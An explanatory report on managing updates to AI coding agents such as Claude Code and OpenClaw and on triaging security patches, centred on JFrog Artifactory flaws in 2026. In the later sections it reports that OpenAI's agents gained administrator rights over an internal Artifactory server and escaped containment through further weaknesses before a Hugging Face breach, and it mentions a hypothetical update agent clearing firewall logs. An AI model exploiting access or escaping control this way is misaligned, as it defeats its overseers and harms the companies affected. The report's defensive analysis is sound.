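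A harness update matters most to an overnight run when it changes something nobody was watching. On 29 September Anthropic gave background commands a time limit, 30 minutes by default and two hours at most. Three days later it removed the limit from interactive sessions but kept it for unattended ones. An unattended agent that runs a three-hour test suite in the background each night could have finished it before 29 September but not afterwards. Two installations of the same version can also differ, because Claude Code fetches feature flags, switches that Anthropic controls remotely. A setting added on 6 November lets customers stop fetching the flags and use the built-in defaults.

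The makers of connected tools may change them without telling Anthropic or the customer. Many agents also use skills, which are written instructions for doing a type of task and can direct the agent to run commands or open files. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studied the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, another agent. The number of visible skills nearly doubled in 91 days, and most of those listed in June had appeared within two months. Anyone installing one of these has little history by which to judge how its author handles updates.

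An update can also change what a permission rule does even if the customer hasn't edited the rule. Since 9 November, tool calls by "mods" (plugins that alter how Claude Code works) no longer trigger approval prompts, even if the user has written a rule requiring them. Rules that forbid an action still apply. A change to the list of approved tool servers on 20 October meant that some servers a company had left off its list would load after the upgrade. Other changes tighten access. Since 14 October, permission to use one tool server no longer covers others with similar names, which is safer but could leave an overnight run without a tool it had used the night before.

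### From August's announcement to October's reversal

Anthropic took about two months to make auto mode the default. It announced the change on 7 August, a week before it took effect on the main individual and team plans. Enterprise customers and those using outside cloud providers stayed on the old default at first, so that administrators had time to review the change. Anthropic planned to include them within about a month, but took until late September.

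| Date | Sessions affected, if nobody had set a permission mode | New default |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | New sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans | Auto mode |
| 25 September | Interactive sessions through outside cloud providers, or with usage reporting off | Auto mode |
| 28 September | Interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider | Auto mode |
| 29 September | Scripted sessions through outside providers, or with usage reporting off | Auto mode |
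| 16 October | Scripted sessions through outside providers, with usage reporting off or on a fresh installation | Ordinary permission mode |

Suppose a company runs an agent from a nightly script through Amazon's cloud service, installs each update immediately and has never chosen a permission mode. The agent would have run under the ordinary permission rules on 28 September, under an automated check from 29 September, and under the ordinary rules again from 16 October, even though nobody at the company had changed its settings. One line in the script naming the permission mode would have prevented both switches.

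The published test results were going out of date over the same period. The July comparison with Codex used Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, and its footnote already warned of a newer OpenAI release. Anthropic's product was changing just as fast. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes*, an outside feed, listed version 2.1.335 on 3 December, 130 version numbers and 139 days after the one tested, though some of those versions may never have reached customers.

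### How three updates made Claude Code worse

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints in Fortune on 14 April. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes the company had made.

The earliest change, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Effort controls how long the model thinks, and at the high setting some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. The company explained the change in the product and let users reverse it, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April after users said they preferred better answers to faster ones.

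The 26 March change is the most relevant to unattended agents. A model's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear this reasoning once, after a session had been inactive for an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Because of a bug, Claude Code cleared it again on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic thinks the bug also explains why some people used up their allowance faster than expected.

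Suppose the agent repairing the online shop's tests found a discount overnight that looked wrong, but left it alone after working out that it followed a tax rule. When the programmer asks it to continue in the morning, the agent no longer has that reasoning and might change the discount by mistake.

Stale sessions can be routine for someone who leaves an agent to work unattended, as they were for the developer in Khan and K S's study, although Anthropic describes them as a corner case.

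The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's daily use of the product. Two unrelated changes helped to hide it. One was an experiment that ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released the fix on 10 April.

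The last of the three changes, added on 16 April, was an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models, and removed the instruction on 20 April.

Willison (2026) pointed out in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post that borrows Anthropic's title, that the models were not at fault. All three faults were in the harness, and customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API did not have these problems. Pinning the model would therefore have protected nobody. Staying on a harness version from before March probably would have helped, though Anthropic doesn't address this. But a team that froze its harness version in the first days of April would have kept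 the memory bug.

Pinning a version can't help when the fault is on the vendor's servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. Anthropic at first found it hard to tell the resulting complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

After the 2026 case, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the same build as customers and that it would release riskier changes gradually. Gradual release limits how many people a bad update reaches, but two colleagues can then have different versions of the agent on the same day, which makes a problem harder to recognise. The spring faults had looked like a vague, inconsistent decline partly because each change reached different users at different times.

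### OpenClaw, which users run themselves

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own machines and talk to through services such as Telegram and WhatsApp. By default, it checks daily for a new version, but users decide which version to run.

OpenClaw has released new versions at an uneven pace. realvco's *OpenClaw Release Notes*, an outside list, shows releases on 26, 27 and 29 April. In June OpenClaw began numbering its releases in order within each month. Version 2026.6.11 came out on 30 June (OpenClaw, 2026), which suggests up to 11 releases that month. The first July version came out on the 13th (OpenClaw, 2026). Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* lists 2026.11.3 on 10 November.

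Security flaws have been a strong reason to install updates promptly. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 advisories (public notices of security flaws) for OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 May, or nearly six a day. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorted the 470 that had appeared by 15 April. Of these, 121 were in the gateway that clients connect to, 119 in the handling of incoming messages, and 77 in the part that decides which commands the agent may run. A common mistake was to judge a command by its wording, as the filters in Zhong and colleagues' reports also did. Someone who stays on an old version may therefore be relying on a permission check with known flaws.

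Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents on the Patch Path* that OpenClaw had 629 of the advisories GitHub reviewed in 2026 up to 23 September, the most of any project but only 6% of the total. The count is high partly because more researchers had started looking for flaws by spring and the project had improved its process for publishing them.

Many users were slow to install the fixes, or never did. In February, the security company SecurityScorecard scanned the internet for publicly reachable OpenClaw installations. It found 40,214 and considered 63% of the deployments it observed vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* explains that they ran vulnerable versions and that an attacker could have taken complete control of 12,812 of them. WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical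 Vulnerabilities* (2026), a Western Australian government notice, lists every version before 2026.1.29 as affected by a group of critical flaws.

These figures are old and cover only installations visible from the internet. CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, reports a sharp fall from the February peak to 63,070 live installations on 31 March. That total, from Censys, is higher than SecurityScorecard's because the two companies counted differently, and it doesn't show how many installations were out of date. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), which tracked versions of a program for running language models, points out that an old version number doesn't prove an attacker could get in, because each installation's settings matter too.

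OpenClaw's developers can't give an exact current figure either. The software's daily check reports the version but nothing that identifies the installation, so several reports may come from the same installation. Users can also switch the check off.

### Handling an update

A team that runs an agent overnight can start by recording the exact model, the harness version, the tools and their versions, and the permission settings for every run. "Sonnet" isn't precise enough, since it meant a different model in October than in August. If the agent's work gets worse, the team can then compare the record of the bad run with that of the last good one.

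Pinning keeps those parts fixed until someone has checked the new ones. For Claude Code, this means naming the model version and permission mode, holding the harness at a chosen version and turning off the remote switches. OpenClaw can install any version by number, but OpenClaw's *Release channels* explains that this choice applies only once, and the next ordinary update returns to the user's selected channel. That update also updates many plugins after the main program, so a user who wants to keep the same plugins has to pin them separately.

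Someone then has to read the changes. Claude Code's changelog entry for 9 November lists 29 additions and changes, and the page collapses long lists of bug fixes. The change that exempts mods from approval prompts is two lines below new wording for an "Upgrade to Max" option. Bonsai, a software vendor that analysed the changelog, found that Anthropic had released something on 258 days in 18 months, and that the releases had become much longer but not more frequent. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* combined 1,186 sets of code changes from 281 contributors, which would take about 40 hours to read at two minutes per set.

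No team will do that for every release, so it makes sense to search the release notes for permissions, time limits, defaults and the features the team uses. Some short entries still need thought. On 7 October, for example, Anthropic withdrew a message that had told the agent that a refusal rules out the outcome and not just the exact command. A team that relies on refusals would want to check what its agent now does after one.

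Before installing the new version widely, the team can run it on copies of its own tasks. Many faults show up within one or two attempts. The team can ask the agent for something forbidden, start a three-hour command, and resume a session after a long break. The test should also cover customers' own rules. At the self-driving company Nuro, Vorwerck reports, engineers forbid the most dangerous commands outright, and an engineering manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

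Rules that a model interprets need more attempts. Claude Code lets customers add hooks, which are their own checks that run at set points. On 8 October Anthropic fixed a fault that made hooks written as instructions, such as "Block commands that…", allow actions they should have blocked. On the same day it added an option to block the action if a command or web hook fails to run. Without that option, the action goes through.

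If the tests go well, the team can give the new version to one agent with low-risk work, wait a week, and then update the rest. During that week, the team needs a baseline for comparison, such as how often sessions include a blocked action. The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its session transcripts included an action blocked by auto mode. A jump to 25% after an update would suggest that either the agent or the check that blocks actions had changed.

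If alerts fall to zero, the cause might be a fault in the measurement. On 21 October Anthropic added a signal that Claude Code sends to monitoring systems whenever a safeguard stops or questions an action. On 27 October it stopped sending that signal. A team that relied on the signal for alerts would have received none from then on, however badly its agents behaved.

The team should have practised going back to the old version. OpenClaw can preview an update without installing it, and asks for confirmation before moving to an older version. If an update fails and OpenClaw can't confirm that the previous version is working again, it leaves the service stopped for someone to inspect. This is sensible, but if it happens overnight, the agent stays down until staff arrive. Conversations may also lose information when the version changes. Since 4 November, Claude Code may drop the model's earlier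 reasoning when someone resumes a conversation begun on certain older versions, so it is safer to finish long jobs before switching.

### How many test runs are enough

A set of test runs without a failure only puts an upper limit on the agent's failure rate. If an agent fails on a share *p* of its runs, independently each time, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For 300 runs, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000, runs without a failure. One failure in those 3,000 runs would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

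If a company's agents do 100 tasks a night, a 1% failure rate means an average of one failure a night, and a 0.1% rate means an average of one every ten nights. The 300 clean runs are too few to tell these two rates apart.

Suppose a run takes 20 minutes and costs $2. The smaller test then costs $600 and the larger one $6,000. With 50 runs at a time, the larger test takes 20 hours, which fits into a week. But if the team repeats the larger test on a new release every week, it will spend about $312,000 a year and will also have to judge whether each run succeeded. It would still skip most versions of Claude Code, which had nearly six changelog entries a week in October.

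Combining test runs from several releases limits their average failure rate, but the newest release could be much worse than that average. Ten weekly releases with 300 clean runs each give 3,000 clean runs, which support an upper limit of 0.1% on the average failure rate of the ten versions. If the other nine never fail, the newest, which the company is about to use, could still fail 1% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Three hundred runs of the same ten tasks give much less information about an eleventh task than independent runs would.

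Small losses of quality are just as hard to detect. If an agent completes 80% of its tasks and an update lowers this to 77%, a team would need about 2,900 runs on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop by the usual statistical standard. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces the number somewhat. Few customers could have spotted a 3% drop like the one April's word limits caused, so they unsurprisingly reported impressions instead.

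A large test is easier to justify for a new model, which can change everything the agent does, than for a weekly harness release. For a harness release, a team can check the features that changed and rely on the agent's narrow access to limit the damage from any problems the team misses.

### What pinning costs

A team misses more security fixes the longer it stays on an old version. A customer who had pinned Claude Code in September would still have had the faulty hooks after 8 October, and anyone who read the changelog would have known about the fault. When the team does update, it receives every change since its old version at once, which makes the new version harder to test.

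New versions can also introduce flaws. A notice in NixOS's security tracker describes one that appeared in OpenClaw 2026.3.22 and remained until 2026.6.6, which let a WhatsApp group's identity pass as a trusted sender's. People who stayed on a slightly older version never had this flaw, but they kept all the weaknesses that other updates had fixed by then. With several advisories a day that spring, waiting was riskier than updating for an agent that strangers could message, though it might have been reasonable for one that only read files on an isolated machine.

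As a compromise, OpenClaw now publishes monthly extended-stable releases, which keep an older set of features and add security and reliability fixes from later versions. OpenClaw's *Release policy* states that they include the official plugins but not the native apps. They never install automatically, so someone still has to apply each fix. Each release is supported until the next monthly one, and for at least one month, so a team has to be ready to upgrade about once a month.

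Other parts of an agent may come with a similar deadline. LiteLLM makes software that passes an agent's requests to models from different companies. According to its *Release cadence changes and an LTS version pilot*, LiteLLM has actively supported only its four most recent stable release lines since 29 June, and in November it began a one-month trial of a version with longer support.

Pinning a hosted model or feature works only until the vendor withdraws it. On 31 October Anthropic announced that it would remove the fast mode of Opus 4.8 on 30 November, after which fast-mode requests would return an error instead of running on the same model at normal speed. A nightly script that still used fast mode would stop working, and its owners had 30 days to test a replacement.

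## Security patches in 2026: how teams decide what to install first

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents got online through Artifactory, a program that stores software packages and supplies them to a company's machines. Many other companies use it, and those that ran their own copy suddenly had to fix weaknesses that AI models had found in someone else's test.

JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, released a fixed version, 7.161.15, on 27 July. JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* lists nine weaknesses that this version fixes. Willison (2026) counted eight that were credited to OpenAI staff. The public record of another, JFrog's *Potential unauthorized modification of Artifactory internal metadata* (2026), names a researcher at Oligo Security, which would account for the ninth.

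According to The Hacker News' *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026), neither company had linked any of the published weaknesses to the agents' escape or explained what access an attacker would need beforehand. Customers' security teams had to decide how urgent the update was without these two facts, which are among the most useful for that decision.

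### What Artifactory's customers had to install

Customers of JFrog's cloud service didn't need to do anything, because JFrog had already updated its own servers. Everyone else had to install a version that also changed how Artifactory worked. The new version could block downloads for Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud systems, until an administrator allowed the address they came from. It also included a new version of Java, and some Kubernetes installations would fail to upgrade until someone removed a setting JFrog no longer supported.

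JFrog also patched five older branches, each with an earlier set of features. A customer on one of these could fix the weaknesses by installing that branch's patch, probably with fewer other changes than by moving to a newer branch.

JFrog fixed another 21 weaknesses on 12 August, four on 25 August and a critical one on 28 August. By 2 November the 7.161 branch had received at least ten more releases, or about one every ten days. JFrog listed 43 security advisories from 27 July to 28 August 2026, compared with 20 from December 2021 to January 2026.

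More weaknesses probably turned up in Artifactory that summer because people were looking harder and knew what to look for, not because the program had become worse. Three of the weaknesses fixed on 27 July could make Artifactory contact addresses it shouldn't, each through a different package format. On 25 August JFrog fixed the same kind of weakness in two more places. OpenAI's staff also kept contributing, and Lutra Security credits one of them with finding a weakness fixed on 12 August. A team that installs a large security release should therefore expect others soon after it.

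Artifactory is only one of the products a company has to keep up to date. Going by the figures in Segal and colleagues' study of OpenClaw, GitHub reviewed roughly 10,000 security advisories for open-source software between January and 23 September 2026, or about 40 a day. Most companies use only a small part of that software, but they have to work out which part.

### Finding, publishing, patching and attacking a weakness

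The number of weaknesses found is a poor measure of how many a security team needs to worry about. The vendor may reject a finding, and a confirmed weakness may already have a patch or never attract an attacker.

JFrog hasn't disclosed how many Artifactory weaknesses OpenAI's agents found. It published 43 weaknesses in about five weeks, each with a fix, and rated 18 of them high or critical. Older releases had already fixed four of the 13 it published on 27 July, so customers who updated routinely had those fixes without knowing it.

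A team that looks only at CVE numbers, the public identifiers for weaknesses, might underestimate the reasons to update. The notes for 7.161.15 also list at least five security fixes without CVE numbers among the ordinary bug fixes, and JFrog rated four of them critical, though these could be the same weaknesses described twice.

In the OpenAI case, the agents gained administrator rights over the company's copy of Artifactory on 26 June, a month before JFrog announced the fixes. Until then, other customers could do little about the weakness because they had not heard of it.

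JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that the speed of fixing is now the most important factor in security. It reports that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, but doesn't date that event. If it means the incident OpenAI opened on 5 July, the system can only have been patched against the weaknesses known at the time, because the agents soon got out again through another weakness. In that case, other customers would also have waited about three weeks longer for the announcement, although some of the fixes may have reached them earlier in routine releases.

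The patch for the critical weakness of 28 August came out before the attacks. The weakness was a login flaw that could let anyone with network access to an Artifactory server become its administrator. Fastly's *CVE-2026-82329* counted attempts to exploit it against the websites and services that Fastly protects. SC Media's *JFrog Artifactory flaw exploited days after patch release* reported that watchTowr, a security research group, had seen real attacks by early on 1 September.

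| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 28 August | JFrog published the flaw and the fix. Fastly saw no attempts |
| 29–30 August | Fastly saw only single-digit numbers of attempts |
| Monday 31 August | About 75,000 attempts, mostly from services that test companies' defences |
| Tuesday 1 September | Someone published a working attack. About 171,000 attempts |
| Wednesday 2 September | About 406,000 attempts. The US government listed the flaw as under attack |
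| Saturday 5 September | Deadline for US federal agencies to fix it |

An attempt doesn't necessarily lead to a break-in, and many of these probably reached servers that didn't run Artifactory. Fastly also sells a firewall that blocks the attack. Still, a team that installed the fix on Monday morning would have been protected before nearly all of this traffic arrived, while a team that reviewed patches every second Friday could have been exposed for the whole week.

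### Five questions about each patch

Security teams sort patches by urgency, a process they call triage. It can begin with checking whether the company has the affected software, which is harder than it sounds because the team needs to know the exact version as well as the name. For example, version 7.161.19 came out on 25 August and still had the login flaw, so a team that had updated on Thursday had to update again on Friday.

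Very old versions are harder to judge. Bissett (2026), in *JFrog Patched Every Supported Artifactory Branch in a Day*, points out that JFrog supports each branch for 18 months, and that branches 7.104 and older are not listed as either affected or fixed. They may be safe, or JFrog may not have checked them. Teams still running them have to upgrade to a supported branch to be sure, which is a much bigger job than installing a patch.

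The team then asks whether an attacker can reach the software. A server on the public internet is usually more urgent to patch than one inside the company's network. But OpenAI's copy of Artifactory was an internal service, and the attackers were agents that OpenAI had connected to it. A company that runs unattended agents should treat anything the agents can reach as exposed to attack, even if nobody outside can connect to it. After the incident, JFrog similarly advised companies to assume that agents will find and use every accessible resource.

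Whether anyone is attacking a weakness matters more than almost anything else in deciding which patch to install first, but this can change within a day, as it did for the login flaw.

The team also has to consider what an attacker could damage and what the update could break. An attacker who controls Artifactory can alter the finished programs stored there, which the company may then install on its own systems or ship to customers. The specialists quoted by SC Media considered it a prime target for this reason. Installing 7.161.15 without checking the settings could stop the company's nightly builds if they depend on Terraform downloads from an unusual address.

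A temporary workaround can give the team time to test the patch. For the login flaw, JFrog told customers who couldn't upgrade quickly to add their own secret key to a settings file and restart one service. Companies could also use a firewall rule from Fastly or take the server off the internet. JFrog's change protected the server itself, whereas a firewall at the edge of the network would not stop an agent that was already inside.

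The table applies these questions to the login flaw and to a minor weakness that JFrog published on 12 August. The minor weakness could reveal the names of private software releases (OpenCVE, *CVE-2026-65926*, 2026).

| Question | Login flaw | Release-name flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Is the software present? | Self-run Artifactory, 7.161 branch before 7.161.20 | Self-run Artifactory, 7.161 branch before 7.161.16 |
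| Who could use it? | Anyone who can reach the server | A low-level user, or anyone if anonymous access is on |
| Is anyone attacking it? | Yes, by 1 September | No known attacks |
| What could fail? | The attacker becomes administrator | The attacker learns the names and versions of private releases |
| Can the company shield it? | Yes, with an extra key or a firewall rule | Partly, by turning off anonymous access |
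| Severity score (0–10) | 9.8 | 3.1 |

Most patches fall between these extremes, and sometimes the team can't answer the questions at all. JFrog's update of 26 October fixed several high-severity weaknesses, but JFrog withheld the details to protect customers who hadn't yet upgraded. This hinders attackers, but it also prevents customers from telling whether their own settings expose them. If an agent or an outsider can reach the server, it is sensible to assume it is vulnerable and install the update.

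### Known attacks and predicted attacks

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), which helps teams see which flaws attackers are using. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, CISA began the list in 2021 and ordered federal agencies to fix everything on it by set deadlines. Companies worldwide use it to rank their own patches.

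A weakness's presence on CISA's list is good evidence that it is dangerous, but the listing can come late. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) records that CISA listed the login flaw on 2 September. That was five days after the fix and the busiest day in Fastly's figures. A team that ranked patches only by this list would have had no reason to hurry before then.

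The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a given weakness somewhere in the world within the next 30 days. Many websites show two EPSS numbers that are easy to confuse. For example, Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2024-3505* gives an older Artifactory weakness a score of 0.005, which means a 0.5% chance of attack, and a ranking of 64.2%, which means that about 64% of weaknesses have a lower score. Anyone who mistakes the ranking for the probability will overestimate the danger by a factor of 128.

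EPSS doesn't account for whether a particular company's server is reachable or what it holds. A vulnerability with a 2% score on a server that supplies software to every customer may deserve attention before one with a 10% score on a machine that runs the office display screens. The score is the probability of an attack anywhere in the world, so it doesn't give the chance that a particular company will be attacked.

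CISA records its own assessment of many weaknesses. Twelve minutes after JFrog published the one credited to Oligo Security, CISA noted that there was no known attack, that an attacker couldn't easily automate one and that the damage would be partial. An entry made that early can reflect only what was public at the time, and it wasn't yet public which Artifactory weaknesses OpenAI's agents had used.

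### The US government's new deadlines

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk weaknesses quickly and defer work on lower-risk ones. One reason it gave was that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack.

Agencies previously had more uniform deadlines. Automox, which sells patching software, summarises them as 15 days for systems reachable from the internet and roughly two weeks for any flaw on the known-exploited list. A two-week deadline, counted from when the login flaw was listed, would have fallen on 16 September, well after attacks surged.

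The new directive, BOD 26-04, uses four criteria: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the weakness is on the known-exploited list, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives them. Tenable describes a table with 16 tiers, which is how many combinations four yes-or-no answers would produce. VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* gives the possible deadlines as three days, 14 days, 60 days or the next scheduled upgrade.

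If a weakness meets all four conditions, the agency has three days and must also check whether anyone has already broken in, CyberScoop reports. The check matters because a patch closes the hole but doesn't remove an intruder. One of SC Media's interviewees wanted every company that had run a vulnerable version of Artifactory to cancel and reissue all its administrator tokens.

Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the government's approval programme for cloud services, requires matching rules from the same date. The directive doesn't bind other companies, but Inside Privacy reports that CISA's acting director strongly encouraged them to adopt similar policies.

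The Hugging Face case revealed a weakness in ranking patches by exposure. OpenAI's internal copy of Artifactory would presumably not have counted as publicly exposed, so it would have had a later deadline than a copy on the internet. The later deadline is reasonable for an agency worried about outside attackers, but a company with agents inside its network should be stricter about internal systems.

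Shorter deadlines also don't give teams more time to fix vulnerabilities. Tenable cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that organisations fully fixed a smaller share of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 than in 2024, when they fixed 38%. If most organisations couldn't fix all the most urgent vulnerabilities under the old rules, being allowed to defer the rest may help them more than a tighter deadline.

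### What happens to a patch queue over six months

Suppose 120 patches a week are relevant to a company, and its staff can test and install 100. The backlog grows by 20 a week, so after 26 weeks, 520 patches are waiting. If the staff always install the oldest first, a new patch will then wait more than five weeks. By comparison, attackers tried to exploit the login flaw hundreds of thousands of times in less than a week.

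Automatic installation can shrink the backlog. The company might let office laptops and test machines update themselves, because a bad update there is easy to reverse. If this covers 40 of the 120 weekly patches, and two of those fail and need a person, the staff have 82 patches a week to handle instead of 120. They can handle 100, so they reduce the backlog of 520 by 18 a week and clear it in about 29 weeks.

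Ranking by known attacks shortens the wait for the most urgent patches. Suppose three of the 120 patches that arrive each week fix weaknesses that attackers are already using. If the staff install those first, the three patches wait a day or two instead of five weeks. That leaves room for 97 others a week, but 117 arrive, so the backlog still reaches 520, though it consists of patches that seemed less urgent when they arrived.

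Some of the 520 weaknesses will become urgent later. If each had a 0.5% chance of attack somewhere in the next month, attackers would start using two or three of them on average. The company therefore has to compare the whole backlog with the latest list of attacks every day, which a program can do in seconds.

The two measures work best together, because ranking protects the company while automatic installation reduces the backlog. But the example assumes that every patch takes the same effort, and a laptop update that needs a restart takes much less work than an Artifactory upgrade that might break the nightly builds.

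Keeping even one product up to date can take a lot of staff time. The 7.161 branch of Artifactory had at least 11 releases in the 14 weeks from 27 July to 2 November. If each takes three hours to read about, test and install, that comes to 33 hours. A company that ran 50 such products would need 1,650 hours, or three people working full time. Installing only the releases with security fixes would still mean installing at least six of the 11, and the public notes for two others don't describe their contents.

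Security staff say they are under strain. Higgins, writing for IT Brew, describes half of the job as trying to keep up with attackers. One executive he interviewed said that attacks had risen massively in 2026 and that companies had not increased their response to match. These are impressions, mostly from people whose companies sell security products, and the article includes no measurements of hours worked or patches missed.

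### Installing at once or waiting

The login flaw is a strong argument for installing patches immediately. A company that waits a week before installing any new version would have stayed vulnerable until 4 September, through the two busiest days in Fastly's count.

A case from the end of that month supports waiting. Zorz (2026) reported in *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* that attackers had broken into an Artifactory server belonging to OpenInfra Europe, which supports open-source infrastructure software. If they altered any packages, a company that fetched new versions automatically could have installed the attackers' code within minutes, while one that waited a week might have heard about the breach first.

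These cases are connected, because a company that is slow to patch its package server can pass tampered software to everyone who updates promptly from it. Some of the other weaknesses JFrog fixed in August could have caused this. One allowed an attacker without an account to make Artifactory store untrusted packages and distribute them later.

A genuine update can also be faulty. On 12 August JFrog closed a weakness in Artifactory's "Remember Me" login. On 8 September it fixed a fault that had stopped some people who logged in that way from uploading files through the web page. JFrog doesn't say whether the security fix caused the fault, but security fixes often make a program refuse things it used to accept, some of which may be legitimate.

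Waiting to install updates lowers the risk of installing malicious code but leaves known weaknesses open for longer. Suppose a company installs 1,000 package updates a month, and one in 10,000 contains malicious code. If it installs them immediately, it has a 9.5% chance of installing at least one malicious update in a month. If a seven-day wait gives others time to discover nine out of ten malicious updates, the chance falls to about 1%. But if one of each month's 1,000 updates fixes a weakness that attackers begin using on the fourth day, the wait leaves the company exposed to that attack for three days.

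The company can avoid most of this conflict by exempting security fixes from the wait. If 50 of the 1,000 updates are security fixes and the company installs them immediately, its chance of installing a malicious update rises from about 1% to 1.4%, and it no longer spends those three days exposed. All these numbers are invented for illustration. The exemption works well because security fixes are a small share of all updates.

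The exemption must not depend on the update's own description, because an attacker could label a malicious package an urgent security fix. A separate vendor notice is safer, since an attacker would have to tamper with both the update and the notice. Government notices provide a further check but take longer. The Canadian notice about the login flaw came out on 1 September, four days after the patch and on the day the attacks became widespread.

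Waiting also works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. If every company waited a week, fewer people would run the new version during that week, and some faults would appear only when everyone installed it on the eighth day. Security firms' automatic scans could still find malicious code, because they don't depend on anyone installing the update.

Digital signatures protect against tampering without delaying updates. A package's makers sign it, and the machine installing it rejects it if it has been altered since. One of SC Media's interviewees recommended this so that altered packages couldn't run even if an attacker controlled the server that supplied them. A signature doesn't help if the attacker changes the code before the makers sign it, or if the makers introduce a fault themselves.

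A vendor can make a quick update less risky by keeping it small. On 26 October JFrog released security fixes for the 7.161 and 7.146 branches of Artifactory and opened a new branch, 7.173. The new branch changed how Artifactory responds to anonymous users, required an upgrade to a related service and could make another JFrog product disappear from the screen for 25 minutes. It had three more releases in the next eight days. Customers could install the small update at once and leave the new branch for later.

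### Whether AI can help with the patching

JFrog argues that an AI model able to find a weakness no human had found can help defenders fix it before attackers exploit it. The company also says that pairing its security staff with AI models has made finding and fixing vulnerabilities faster than ever. It gives no figures, and it was writing about an incident that had drawn unwelcome attention to its product.

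Faster fixes from vendors don't help a customer who can't install them. In the queue example, an AI tool that helps vendors write fixes sooner could raise the number of patches from 120 a week to 150. If the team could still install only 100 a week, its backlog after 26 weeks would be 1,300 patches instead of 520, leaving more weaknesses open even though more fixes were available.

AI tools that test updates would increase capacity instead. A tool that let the staff handle 125 patches a week would stop the original backlog from growing. An agent could install each update on a copy of the company's systems, run the nightly builds and report what failed. This is a fairly safe use of an agent, because the copy needs no customer data or live passwords, and a person can read the results before anything changes on the live system.

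Letting the agent also install the update on the live system would save more time, but it would need powerful access to many machines. Someone could misuse that access, as in the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario of an update agent that also cleared the firewall logs. A company could let the agent install only updates that had passed their tests, and give it no permission to delete anything. One of the security executives Higgins interviewed described the AI tools now reaching the market as first-generation products, which is a good reason to start with the test copies.

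### Are most weaknesses safe to ignore?

Many security teams reassure themselves that attackers never use most weaknesses. The summer's Artifactory advisories fit this view. Of the 43 flaws, only the login flaw has been publicly reported in attacks on many companies. Rushing all 43 fixes would have been a poor use of time if the other 42 flaws were harmless.

Most weaknesses are never attacked, but nobody knows in advance which ones will be, and the risk across a long list can be high. If a company leaves 200 weaknesses unpatched, each with a 0.5% chance of being attacked somewhere in the world in the next month, the chance that attackers use at least one is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the attacks are independent. The company itself may not be among the victims.

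Weaknesses can also be more serious in combination than individually. JFrog rated five of the nine weaknesses in the July release high and the other four medium, but warned that several of them together could allow a critical attack if a customer had turned on anonymous access. A team that ranked patches by individual scores might have left some of them for later.

Combining weaknesses takes skill and patience, and that difficulty used to protect ordinary companies. AI agents can keep trying without tiring. In a passage Willison quotes, Hugging Face concluded from the breach that attacks at machine speed make ordinary weaknesses more harmful to defenders, because an agent can try more routes and more quickly replace those that fail.

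For now, the cost of this kind of search limits who can do it. JFrog estimated that the computing behind the July events took 3 million GPU hours, or hours of work by one specialised chip. At $2 an hour, that would cost $6 million, far more than most criminals would spend to break into a car rental firm. But only finding the flaw is expensive. After someone published a working attack on the login flaw on 1 September, anyone could try it on any unpatched server.
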